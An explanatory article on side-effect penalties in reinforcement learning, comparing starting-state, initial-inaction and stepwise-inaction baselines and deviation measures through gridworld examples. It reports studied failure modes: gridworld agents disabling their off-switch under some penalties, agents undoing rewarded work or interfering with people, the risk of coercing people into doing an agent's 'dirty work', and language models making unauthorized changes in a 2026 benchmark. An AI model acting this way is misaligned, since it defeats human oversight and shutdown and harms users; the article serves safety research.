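# Stepwise inaction baselines, inaction rollouts and delayed side effects

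## How a side-effect penalty is built

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. A side effect is a change that the agent makes to its environment without needing to for its task. From 2016 onward, several research groups proposed discouraging side effects with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Measuring the change requires comparing the actual state of the environment with another state, called the baseline, and much of the research concerns which baseline to use. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Using this baseline removes an incentive to undo finished work but does not capture harm that arrives later. Researchers have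 tried to account for delayed harm with inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what happens if the agent stays idle for some time.

### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such accident in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to everything else, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption.

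*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the full reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to write, since the designer builds the agent to solve that task, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could happen. A general penalty on change is a coarse substitute for the environment part. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a careless change is more likely to hurt than to help.

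The underlying problem also occurs in recent systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 11 language models working on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting, account for much of this. On the unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. To detect these changes, the benchmark's designers had to specify which changes were permitted for every task. Researchers proposed general side-effect penalties to spare designers this kind of work, but they tested them on much simpler agents. The main experiments, from 2018 to 2020, use gridworlds, which are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

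### The penalized reward

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and a transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. The agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

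The no-op, written $\varnothing$, is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, require it to have the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The inaction policy takes the no-op at every step. In a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one outcome, $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ under inaction. The environment can change while the agent does nothing, as when a conveyor belt keeps moving or people keep walking about, so $I(s)$ often differs from $s$.

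With these pieces the agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state to which the actual state is compared, and the deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between them as a number. The index is $t+1$ because the penalty applies to the state that the action produces. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

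A penalty lets the agent weigh side effects against reward, which a simpler flat prohibition on irreversible changes would not. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. A prohibition would stop it however large the reward. Suppose instead that the agent is penalized, that breaking a vase counts as a deviation of 1/2 and is penalized once, and that the agent loses 1 unit of reward by walking around the vase. The detour is then the better choice whenever $\beta$ exceeds 2. A large enough reward for the omelette would still outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

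A good $\beta$ is hard to find. If it is too small, the penalty prevents nothing, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. A common procedure starts with a high value and lowers it until the agent completes its task, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a fixed step size can jump straight from a value that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function that encoded what the designer really wanted and was hidden from the agent. Designers outside the laboratory don't have such a function, and if they did, they would have little need for a penalty. The gridworld results therefore show how well a penalty can work with a well-chosen weight, but not how a designer would find that weight.

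*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form. It defines an action's utility as its outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate measured against a reference action.

### Which state to compare with

A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure independently. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two to identify which one causes a given bad incentive. Refining the deviation measure won't remove bad incentives that come from comparing with the wrong state. Other bad incentives come from a poor deviation measure and occur whichever baseline the designer picks.

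The simplest option is the starting-state baseline, which sets $s'_t = s_0$ at every step, so the agent is penalized for any departure from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that such an agent would also resist changes from any other source, including natural processes and other agents, such as people. Preventing these changes is called interference.

A gridworld named Sushi tests for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures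 described below, the score fell to 0 because the agent knocked the dish off the belt before the human could eat it. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, but once the human eats the dish, the agent also loses access to every state that contains the dish, and both measures penalise that further loss.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later defined interference exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their definition, the agent receives no task reward, only the auxiliary term meant to discourage side effects. A baseline policy represents the default course of events, such as doing nothing. The auxiliary term creates an interference incentive if some other policy scores higher than the baseline policy from the initial state. With no task to perform, the agent has no legitimate reason to depart from the default, so any gain from doing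 so must come from meddling.

The initial inaction baseline passes this test in Sushi. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. In a deterministic environment, that is the state reached by applying $I$ to $s_0$ a total of $t$ times. The human eats the sushi in that counterfactual too, so the agent receives no penalty when the human actually eats it. The initial inaction baseline has a different fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action. The stepwise inaction baseline was proposed in response.

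Both forms of inaction are used for comparison, not as models of good conduct. The 2020 paper describes the baseline policy as what happens by default, which may well be bad; its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reference point for measuring an agent's impact from a standard for judging its performance.

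### How to measure the difference

An obvious measure asks how hard it would be to get back from the current state to the baseline state. Let $N_\pi(x; y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach state $y$ from state $x$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a discount used only for this purpose. A state that the agent can reach in $n$ certain steps has reachability $\gamma_r^n$, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance no longer matters, and $R$ is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$.

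Unreachability has a ceiling, and the agent hits it too early. After any irreversible action the baseline state is out of reach and the measure stands at its maximum of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Having broken the first, it has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a remedy, looks at all states instead of one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

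$S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The formula averages, over all states $s$, how much less reachable $s$ is from the current state than from the baseline state. A state that is equally or more reachable from the current state counts as zero.

Their own worked example has two vases, which the agent can break but not repair, and so four states. In A both vases are intact, in B only vase 1 is broken, in C only vase 2 is broken, and in D both are broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the reachabilities are:

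| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both intact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (vase 1 broken) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (vase 2 broken) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (both broken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the baseline state is A and the agent has broken vase 1, so the current state is B. From B the agent can no longer reach A or C, but it can still reach B and D. The measure is $\frac{1}{4}(1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = \frac{1}{2}$. If the agent also breaks vase 2, it loses access to A, B and C, and the measure rises to 3/4, whereas unreachability is 1 in both cases. The measure also depends on the baseline. If vase 2 would have broken anyway, the baseline state is C, and an agent that ends up in B has lost access only to C, so the measure is 1/4.

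Counting states treats every state as equally important. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for some goal that the agent might have had instead. For each function $r$ in the set, $V_r(s)$ is the largest discounted sum of $r$ that the agent could collect starting from $s$. The attainable utility measure is the average change in these values:

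$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big| V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t) \big|.$$

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue these other goals. Their original formula compares actions instead of states. It adds up $|Q_r(s, a) - Q_r(s, \varnothing)|$ over the set, where $Q_r(s, a)$ is the best discounted sum of $r$ available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then divides by the sum of $Q_r(s, \varnothing)$ over the set, so that the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards cancel out. They write $\lambda$ for the weight $\beta$. The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, 30 by default, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in one of their gridworlds. They took this to suggest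 that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others.

Relative reachability is nearly a special case of attainable utility. If each state has its own auxiliary reward function, which gives 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, then attainable utility measures how reachable each state is, provided that the agent cannot collect the same reward twice. The two formulas still differ in one way.

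### Losses only, or gains as well

Relative reachability uses the truncated difference, $\max(x, 0)$, which counts losses of value and ignores gains. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, $|x|$, which counts both. Krakovna and colleagues point out that either function works with either measure, so the function is a third design choice.

In the vase example, suppose vase 1 was about to fall and the agent saved it. The current state is A and the baseline state is B. Every state reachable from B is also reachable from A, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the truncated difference gives a penalty of 0. The absolute difference counts the two states that the rescue kept reachable, A and C, and gives a penalty of 1/2. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, the truncated difference also gives a penalty for the rescue, $(1 - \gamma_r^2)/4$, because the states in which vase 1 is broken are now one step further away.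 At $\gamma_r = 0.9$ this penalty is just under 0.05. A small penalty of this kind is enough to change what an agent does after it has collected its reward.

Turner and colleagues penalized gains in attainable value as well as losses because of shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be switched off if it does nothing. An agent that is off can pursue no goal, so its attainable values in the baseline state are very low, and disabling the off-switch raises all of them. The truncated difference counts only decreases, so it gives no penalty here, whereas the absolute difference counts the gain as a very large change. Turner and colleagues tested this situation in a gridworld named Correction, where the full AUP agent left the switch alone and a variant penalized only for decreases disabled it. In a similar environment with the initial inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues also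 found that agents using the truncated version of either measure disabled the switch, while agents using the absolute version did not.

The absolute difference also discourages changes that people would welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide for free. An impact penalty that ignores whether a change is good or bad gives the system a reason not to use the discovery.

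## Comparing each action with doing nothing, and why this stops offsetting

An agent that compares its surroundings with a world in which it never acted has a reason to undo its own successes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a gridworld named Vase in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper. Vase has the same conveyor belt as Sushi, but the belt carries a vase, which falls off the end and breaks unless the agent removes it. The agent earns 50 points for removing the vase, which it does by stepping into the vase's square. An episode always lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off.

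### The cost of a rescued vase

Suppose the vase would break on step 5 and the agent takes it off the belt on step 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the agent lose one point for each step on which the vase differs from the vase in the baseline state, and ignore the agent's own position.

The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where nobody touched the vase. In that world the vase is on the belt until step 5 and in pieces afterwards. The rescued vase differs from it on every step from 2 to 20, so the agent loses 19 points and finishes with 31. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt on step 6, the vase reaches the end and breaks on step 9. Both worlds contain a broken vase from then on, so the agent loses only 7 points, for steps 2 to 8. It finishes with 43, which means it gains 12 points by destroying the vase it was rewarded for saving.

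Changing the penalty weight won't make the agent rescue the vase and leave it safe. If the penalty is $\beta$ points for each step of difference, the agent gets $50 - 19\beta$ for leaving the vase safe and $50 - 7\beta$ for putting it back, so putting it back scores higher for every positive $\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds 50/7, or about 7.1, both totals are negative, and the agent does better by never touching the vase, which scores 0.

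Krakovna and colleagues saw both failures in 2018. They combined the initial inaction baseline with a distance measure that adds up how far the agent and the vase are from their positions in the baseline state. The agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt when the penalty weight was below a threshold, and left it on the belt when the weight was above it.

### The stepwise baseline

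The stepwise inaction baseline starts the comparison afresh at every step. It takes the state in which the agent actually found itself and asks what would have followed had the agent done nothing there:

$$s'_{t+1} = I(s_t).$$

The initial inaction baseline always starts from $s_0$ instead. The two baselines are the same on the first step of an episode, when $s_t$ is $s_0$, and can differ as soon as the agent has changed something. In an environment with chance events, the distribution $p(\cdot \mid s_t, \varnothing)$ over the states that might follow the no-op replaces the single state $I(s_t)$.

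In the vase example, the agent loses one point for taking the vase off the belt on step 2, because the vase would have stayed there if the agent had done nothing on that step. On step 3, the vase is already off the belt in the previous state. Doing nothing would leave it off, so an idle agent loses no more points from then on. If the agent returns the vase to the belt on step 6, it loses a second point, because the vase would otherwise have stayed off.

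| Baseline | Never touches the vase | Takes it off and leaves it | Takes it off and puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | 0 | 31 | 43 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 49 | 48 |

For a general weight $\beta$, the stepwise totals are 0, $50 - \beta$ and $50 - 2\beta$, so the agent does what the designer wants for any $\beta$ between 0 and 50. The agent is still penalized for a change that the designer asked for, but only once, on the step that earns the reward. It can therefore weigh the penalty for the rescue against the benefit before acting, and has no later penalty to avoid by undoing the rescue. If it does put the vase back, it receives no further penalty when the vase breaks on step 9, because by then the belt carries the vase over the edge whether or not the agent acts.

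The same argument holds for other numbers, as long as the deviation measure is never negative and equals zero when the two states are the same. Unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility all meet these conditions. If the agent takes the no-op in state $s_t$, the next state is $I(s_t)$, which is also the baseline state, so the penalty is zero and no other action can have a lower one. Once the agent has collected its reward, it therefore has nothing to gain from undoing what it did. Under the initial inaction baseline, an idle agent is penalized at every step for as long as its world differs from the counterfactual one. Any action that brings the two together avoids the penalties for all the remaining steps, which add up to more in a longer episode.

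In a random environment, running the no-op twice can produce different outcomes by chance. A penalty based on comparing two such runs could therefore penalize an agent for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' formula, $|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)|$, avoids this because each $Q$ value is an average over outcomes, so when $a$ is the no-op the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero.

### Where the idea came from

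The first version of the relative reachability paper considered only two baselines, the starting state and initial inaction. The second came from 2017 work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who measured an AI system's impact against a world in which nobody had switched it on.

Alexander Turner, later the first author of *Conservative Agency*, worked toward the stepwise comparison in a series of blog posts in 2018. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* addresses what Turner calls clinginess, an agent's tendency to restrain other people to keep its own penalty low. His remedy runs two simulations for every turn, one in which the agent follows its plan through that turn and then stops, and one in which it stops a turn earlier. The agent is penalized exactly once for each effect that appears only in the first simulation and also occurs in the real outcome. Turner was thinking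 about people's reactions, but a commenter on the post connected the idea to offsetting, arguing that a step-by-step comparison avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly and so could remove the agent's reason to undo it.

On his website TurnTrout, Turner next proposed attainable utility preservation, which used the same scheme. For a plan to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the penalty for crossing the room comes from comparing two futures. In one, the agent opens the door, crosses the room and then waits. In the other, it opens the door and then waits. The door is open in both futures, so the agent isn't penalized for it again. Turner wrote that he penalized actions one at a time to prevent offsetting.

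He supported this with a short proof that no further action can reduce the sum of the penalties so far, because every term in the sum is zero or more. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to the initial inaction baseline, under which the agent in the vase example still puts the vase back. It does so because staying idle would add 15 points to the total from step 6 onwards, while putting the vase back adds only 3. Under the stepwise baseline, staying idle adds nothing, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by putting the vase back.

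The argument also covers only offsetting that takes a further action. In a list of requirements for impact measures, also from 2018, Turner distinguishes ex post offsetting, which is undoing something afterwards, from ex ante offsetting, which is arranging in advance for it to be undone. For example, an agent could build a machine that takes the vase off the belt and later puts it back, all at the press of one button. The agent would collect the reward and never have to act again. Turner thought AUP needed an extra check against such plans, which would penalize any action that didn't bring the agent closer to its main goal than doing nothing would. He later wrote that he no longer endorsed using the list to grade impact measures, but the distinction between the two kinds of offsetting doesn't depend on the list.

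Turner and colleagues named the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019. They explained it with a robot rewarded for rescuing things that people have thrown away by mistake. Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in the 2019 revision of their own paper and put "stepwise" in its title.

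### Doing nothing is always free

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid any further penalty by doing nothing, whatever it has done before. The other baselines don't guarantee this. The starting-state baseline penalizes an idle agent when the hands of a clock move, and the initial inaction baseline penalizes it for as long as its past actions still have effects.

A no-op with no penalty also limits the impact of any action the agent will choose. In the 2018 proposal, the main goal is worth between 0 and 1, and doing nothing is worth at least 0. An action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1 is worth less than 0, so the agent never takes it.

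In a small example from TurnTrout, an agent can knock over a bucket of paint, which paints the neighbouring square, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. Its main goal is a painted square. The penalty averages the changes in four auxiliary goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes one of the four unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. Dividing by a unit of 1/2 gives a scaled penalty of 1/2, which leaves the agent with 1/2 of the value of its main goal. Entering the closet rules out two of the four goals, a painted square and being outside. The scaled penalty is then 1 and the agent gains nothing, for a total of −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then stays idle, since entering the closet would bring a penalty and doing nothing would not.

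### The previous state is all that matters

A Markov decision process requires the reward to depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Standard learning algorithms rely on this Markov property. The stepwise penalty satisfies it because $I(s_t)$ depends only on $s_t$.

The initial inaction baseline can break the Markov property. Suppose the agent stands next to a vase that it has taken off the belt. On step 4, the vase in the counterfactual world is still on the belt, but by step 6 it has broken. The agent is in the same state on both steps, but the baseline state differs, so the penalty can differ too. A designer could restore the Markov property by adding the step number to the state, but a 20-step episode could then have up to 20 times as many states. If the start of the episode also varied, the designer would have to add the counterfactual state.

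Turner and colleagues' penalty is a function of $s$ and $a$, so subtracting it from the reward gives a new Markov decision process with the same states and actions. They prove that Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, converges on this new process with probability 1 if the agent explores enough and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The agent can learn the auxiliary values, including those for the no-op, at the same time, and it doesn't have to simulate a world in which it never acted.

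### Other people's reactions become part of the baseline

Turner and colleagues associate each baseline with an assumption about how the environment comes to be in good order. The starting-state baseline fits an environment that someone has already arranged well. The initial inaction baseline fits one that other processes will arrange well if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline fits one that those processes, most importantly people, keep rearranging in response to the agent's actions.

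*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* gives an example in which an agent pushes a vase to the left, into a person's reach, and the person decides to break it. The vase would be intact if the agent had never acted, so the initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the person's decision. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to stop the person. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the push when it pushes. When the person later breaks the vase, they would have done so even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage and has no reason to intervene.

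The baseline also changes when the agent learns something new. In another example on TurnTrout, an agent believes there is a 0.1% chance that a person will switch it off, then sees the person getting the off-switch ready. Doing nothing would now lead to shutdown, so the agent compares its options with being switched off instead of with staying on, as it had expected. Disabling the switch would raise all its auxiliary values from about 0 to 1. The scaled penalty for this is about 1.9, well above the ceiling of 1, so the agent does nothing.

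Turner saw a danger in this treatment of reactions from the beginning. If an agent isn't penalized for what people do in response to it, it can avoid penalties by getting people to do its "dirty work", for example through threats or direct coercion. He described a trade-off between the two comparisons. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted makes the agent responsible for everything that follows, including other people's choices, and so gives it a reason to keep those people from choosing. The step-by-step comparison leaves them free, but it assumes that nobody can corrupt them. He doubted that any simple rule could distinguish a person whom the agent forces to break a vase from a person who merely decides to break one after the agent has acted.

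### Tests on the conveyor belt

Vase and Sushi are useful to compare because the desired behaviours are opposite on nearly the same board. In their 2018 form, they differed only in the object on the belt and whether the agent earned 50 points for removing it. Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties on both boards with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every state. They averaged the results over five runs. They used relative reachability without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), the distance measure described above, and a reset penalty based on how quickly the agent could return to the starting state.

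| Measure | Baseline | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Vase stays safe | Human eats |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Vase stays safe | Agent interferes |
| Distance | Initial inaction | Agent puts vase back | Human eats |
| Distance | Starting state | Vase stays safe | Agent interferes |
| Reset | Starting state | Vase stays safe | Agent interferes |

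The starting-state baseline does well in Vase for the same reason that it fails in Sushi. It rewards the agent for preventing what would normally happen to the object on the belt, and the designer wants that only in Vase. A good result on one of these boards is therefore weak evidence without the result on the other.

Relative reachability with initial inaction failed in a small fraction of Sushi episodes, when the agent knocked the dish off the belt by accident while exploring and then had no reason to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving the agent a goal unrelated to the belt, and the later version of Sushi has one.

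The 2019 revision added the stepwise baseline and attainable utility to the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds, and tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty. Agents that combined the stepwise baseline with relative reachability neither interfered with the sushi nor put the rescued vase back.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a 2019 summary on DeepMind's safety research blog, explains an odd result for unreachability in Sushi. With the starting-state baseline, agents using unreachability did not interfere, unlike those using the other two measures. The starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so unreachability is always at its maximum. The agent therefore gets the same penalty at every step before the goal, which gives it no reason to touch the sushi but wouldn't discourage a harmful action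 either. With the other two baselines, none of the measures led to interference.

### Avoiding offsetting without changing the baseline

In the 2018 results, the vase stayed safe under relative reachability even with the initial inaction baseline, which is an exception to the argument against that baseline. This happened because the measure has no discount and uses a truncated difference.

As the rescued vase in the previous section showed, a measure with both features doesn't penalize a rescue. Here the agent could still put the vase back and let it break, so it hasn't lost access to any state. It gets no penalty for leaving the vase safe and gains nothing by putting it back.

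Now let $\gamma_r$ be less than 1. Consider only two states, one with the vase intact and off the belt, the other with the vase broken, and suppose that breaking the vase takes four steps. By step 6 the baseline state is the broken one. The reachability of the broken state is 1 from the baseline and $\gamma_r^4$ from the current state, which makes the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \gamma_r^4)$$

on every step for which the vase stays safe. At $\gamma_r = 0.996$ this is about 0.008. The amount is tiny, but an agent with nothing else to earn can still improve its total by getting rid of it. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues expected offsetting from the discounted measure if the discount factor was low and the episodes were long. Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability at 0.996 in a similar gridworld with 20-step episodes, and their agent put the vase back. That agent planned with a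 perfect model of the environment, so it could act on differences that a learning agent might never notice.

With the absolute difference, the problem returns even without a discount. The rescue counts as a gain, so the agent receives a penalty of 1/2 on every step until it breaks the vase. A designer who keeps the initial inaction baseline therefore has to ignore gains to protect the vase. But in the experiments described earlier, the agents that disabled their off-switches were the ones whose penalties ignored gains. With the stepwise baseline, the designer can count gains and the agent will still leave a rescued vase alone.

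Most of the stepwise agents in these tests used inaction rollouts rather than comparing only two successor states. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise agents did, and so did Turner and colleagues' planning agents, which predicted what would follow if they waited until step 9. But one of Turner and colleagues' agents learned from experience without a model and compared each action with the no-op over a single step. It didn't put the vase back either, so the one-step comparison was enough to prevent offsetting, at least in that gridworld.

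## Why a one-step comparison misses delayed effects

The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for the later consequences of its past actions. This protects a rescued vase, but it also misses some delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted on that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase.

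### A dropped vase, step by step

Suppose a robot on a high balcony drops a vase at time 0 and then does nothing. The vase is still falling at steps 1 and 2 and is in pieces at step 3. Let the deviation measure be the difference in the number of broken vases between the current state and the baseline state.

| $t$ | Current state $s_t$ | Baseline state $s'_t = I(s_{t-1})$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
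| 1 | Vase in the air, high up | Vase in the robot's hand | 0 |
| 2 | Vase in the air, near the ground | Vase in the air, near the ground | 0 |
| 3 | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 |
| 4 | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 |

The actual and baseline states differ only at step 1, when the vase is not yet broken in either. From step 2 onwards, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already falling, so the vase falls and breaks just as it does in the actual world. The total penalty is therefore zero for any weight $\beta$.

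If the robot had smashed the vase with a hammer at time 0, the first row would show a broken vase against an intact one, and the robot would lose $\beta$ points. Both actions destroy one vase, but only the quicker one is penalized. The initial inaction baseline would penalize the slower one too. In its counterfactual the robot holds the vase for the whole episode, so the actual robot would lose $\beta$ points at step 3 and at every later step.

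The same thing happens with any action that the agent follows by staying idle. In a deterministic environment, suppose the agent takes some action in state $s_t$ and then only the no-op. Because doing nothing is free under the stepwise baseline, the whole penalty for the action and everything that follows from it is

$$\beta \cdot d\big(s_{t+1};\, I(s_t)\big).$$

The comparison happens once, one step after the action, so delayed harm affects the penalty only if the deviation measure can detect it at that moment.

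### What different measures detect

The results below follow from the definitions of the deviation measures, not from experiments.

A measure that compares visible features detects only differences that have already appeared. One step after the drop, counting broken vases gives zero, as in the table. The distance measure from the 2018 experiments would give a small positive number, because the vase has moved away from the robot's hand, but it would give the same number if the vase were falling towards a safety net. A designer could keep adding features such as "falling towards a hard surface" and "standing on a moving belt", but general penalties on change were meant to make such lists unnecessary.

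Reachability and attainable utility instead depend on what the agent could still do from a state. If nobody can catch a falling vase, these measures reflect its loss before it hits the ground.

Take an environment with ten states and ignore the robot's own position. In seven states the vase is intact and safe, in the robot's hand or on one of six shelves. In two it is falling, and in the last it is broken. From any safe state the robot can eventually reach all ten. Once it has let go, it can't catch the vase, so the seven safe states are out of reach. With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability one step after the drop is

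$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{1}{10}\,(7 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0) = 0.7.$$

Smashing the vase with a hammer would also rule out the two falling states and give a value of 0.9. The gap between the values for the drop and the hammer blow shrinks as the number of safe states grows. With 97 safe states instead of seven, the drop would give 0.97 and the hammer blow 0.99. Relative reachability therefore penalizes the drop almost as heavily as the hammer blow, and applies the penalty on the step when the robot lets go.

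Krakovna and colleagues' claim that a stepwise penalty does not capture delayed side effects by default is too broad for relative reachability. In their own example of a vase falling from a high-rise, relative reachability would penalize the agent immediately unless the agent could catch the vase on its way down.

### A vase the agent could still save

The one-step comparison does fail for these measures when the harm is still avoidable. In a 2019 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Suppose the vase has four possible states: beside the belt, on the first belt square, on the second belt square, or broken. The agent needs one step to take the vase off either square and one step to put it back on the first. With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability gives the following penalties if the agent puts the vase on the belt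 and then stays idle.

| $t$ | Current state | Baseline state | Reachable from current state | Reachable from baseline state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First belt square | Beside the belt | All 4 states | All 4 states | 0 |
| 2 | Second belt square | Second belt square | All 4 states | All 4 states | 0 |
| 3 | Broken | Broken | 1 state | 1 state | 0 |

At step 1 the vase is in danger, but the agent can still take it off again, so no state has become unreachable. The same is true at step 2. Between steps 2 and 3 the agent loses that chance, and three of the four states become permanently unreachable. But the agent did nothing on that step, so the loss is the same on both sides of the comparison and the penalty is zero.

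A direct comparison of the broken vase with the vase beside the belt would give 3/4. The stepwise penalty instead compares the safe vase with one that the agent could still save, and later compares the broken vase with itself.

Discounting the reachabilities adds very little to the penalty. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, putting the vase on the belt makes the state beside the belt one step harder to reach, and the penalty at step 1 becomes $(1-\gamma_r)/4$. At $\gamma_r = 0.996$ this is 0.001, whereas the direct comparison would give about 0.75. The penalty reflects how long a rescue would take, so it would be the same if the agent always took the vase off in time.

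A one-step comparison misses the delayed effect because the definitions of $R(x; y)$ and $V_r(s)$ take a maximum over policies. Both describe the best the agent could do from a state, whatever it actually does next. The state at step 1 therefore has the same value whether or not the agent goes on to rescue the vase. Counting gains as well as losses doesn't help, because with $\gamma_r = 1$ there is no difference to count.

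Unreachability and attainable utility follow the same pattern. For attainable utility, the example uses a single auxiliary reward function that gives 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, including the current one, with $\gamma = 0.996$. The attainable utility is $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ points if the vase is safe, about 2 points ($1 + \gamma$) if it has two steps left to fall, and 0 if it is broken. It is also 250 if the vase is on the belt, because an agent pursuing this reward would take the vase off the belt. The table gives the deviation one step after each action, with $\gamma_r = 1$ for the two reachability measures.

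| Measure | Smash the vase | Drop it out of reach | Put it on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of broken vases | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attainable utility | 250 | about 248 | 0 |

The attainable utility figures depend on an auxiliary reward that responds to the vase. Without one, even the hammer blow would go unpenalized, so delay would not explain the lack of a penalty.

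Cases in which the agent might manage a rescue fall between the second and third columns. Suppose the robot on the balcony could catch the falling vase with probability $p$ if it tried. Each of the seven safe states then has reachability $p$ after the drop instead of 0, and the measure is $0.7\,(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ the penalty is only a tenth of the penalty for a vase that nobody could catch. If the robot doesn't try, the vase is certain to break, but the robot receives no further penalty.

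A more capable agent can receive a smaller penalty for the same careless act. A slow robot that lets go of a vase can't catch it before it breaks, so relative reachability penalizes the robot for letting go. A robot fast enough to catch the vase every time loses no options by letting go, and it receives no penalty if it then stands still while the vase falls.

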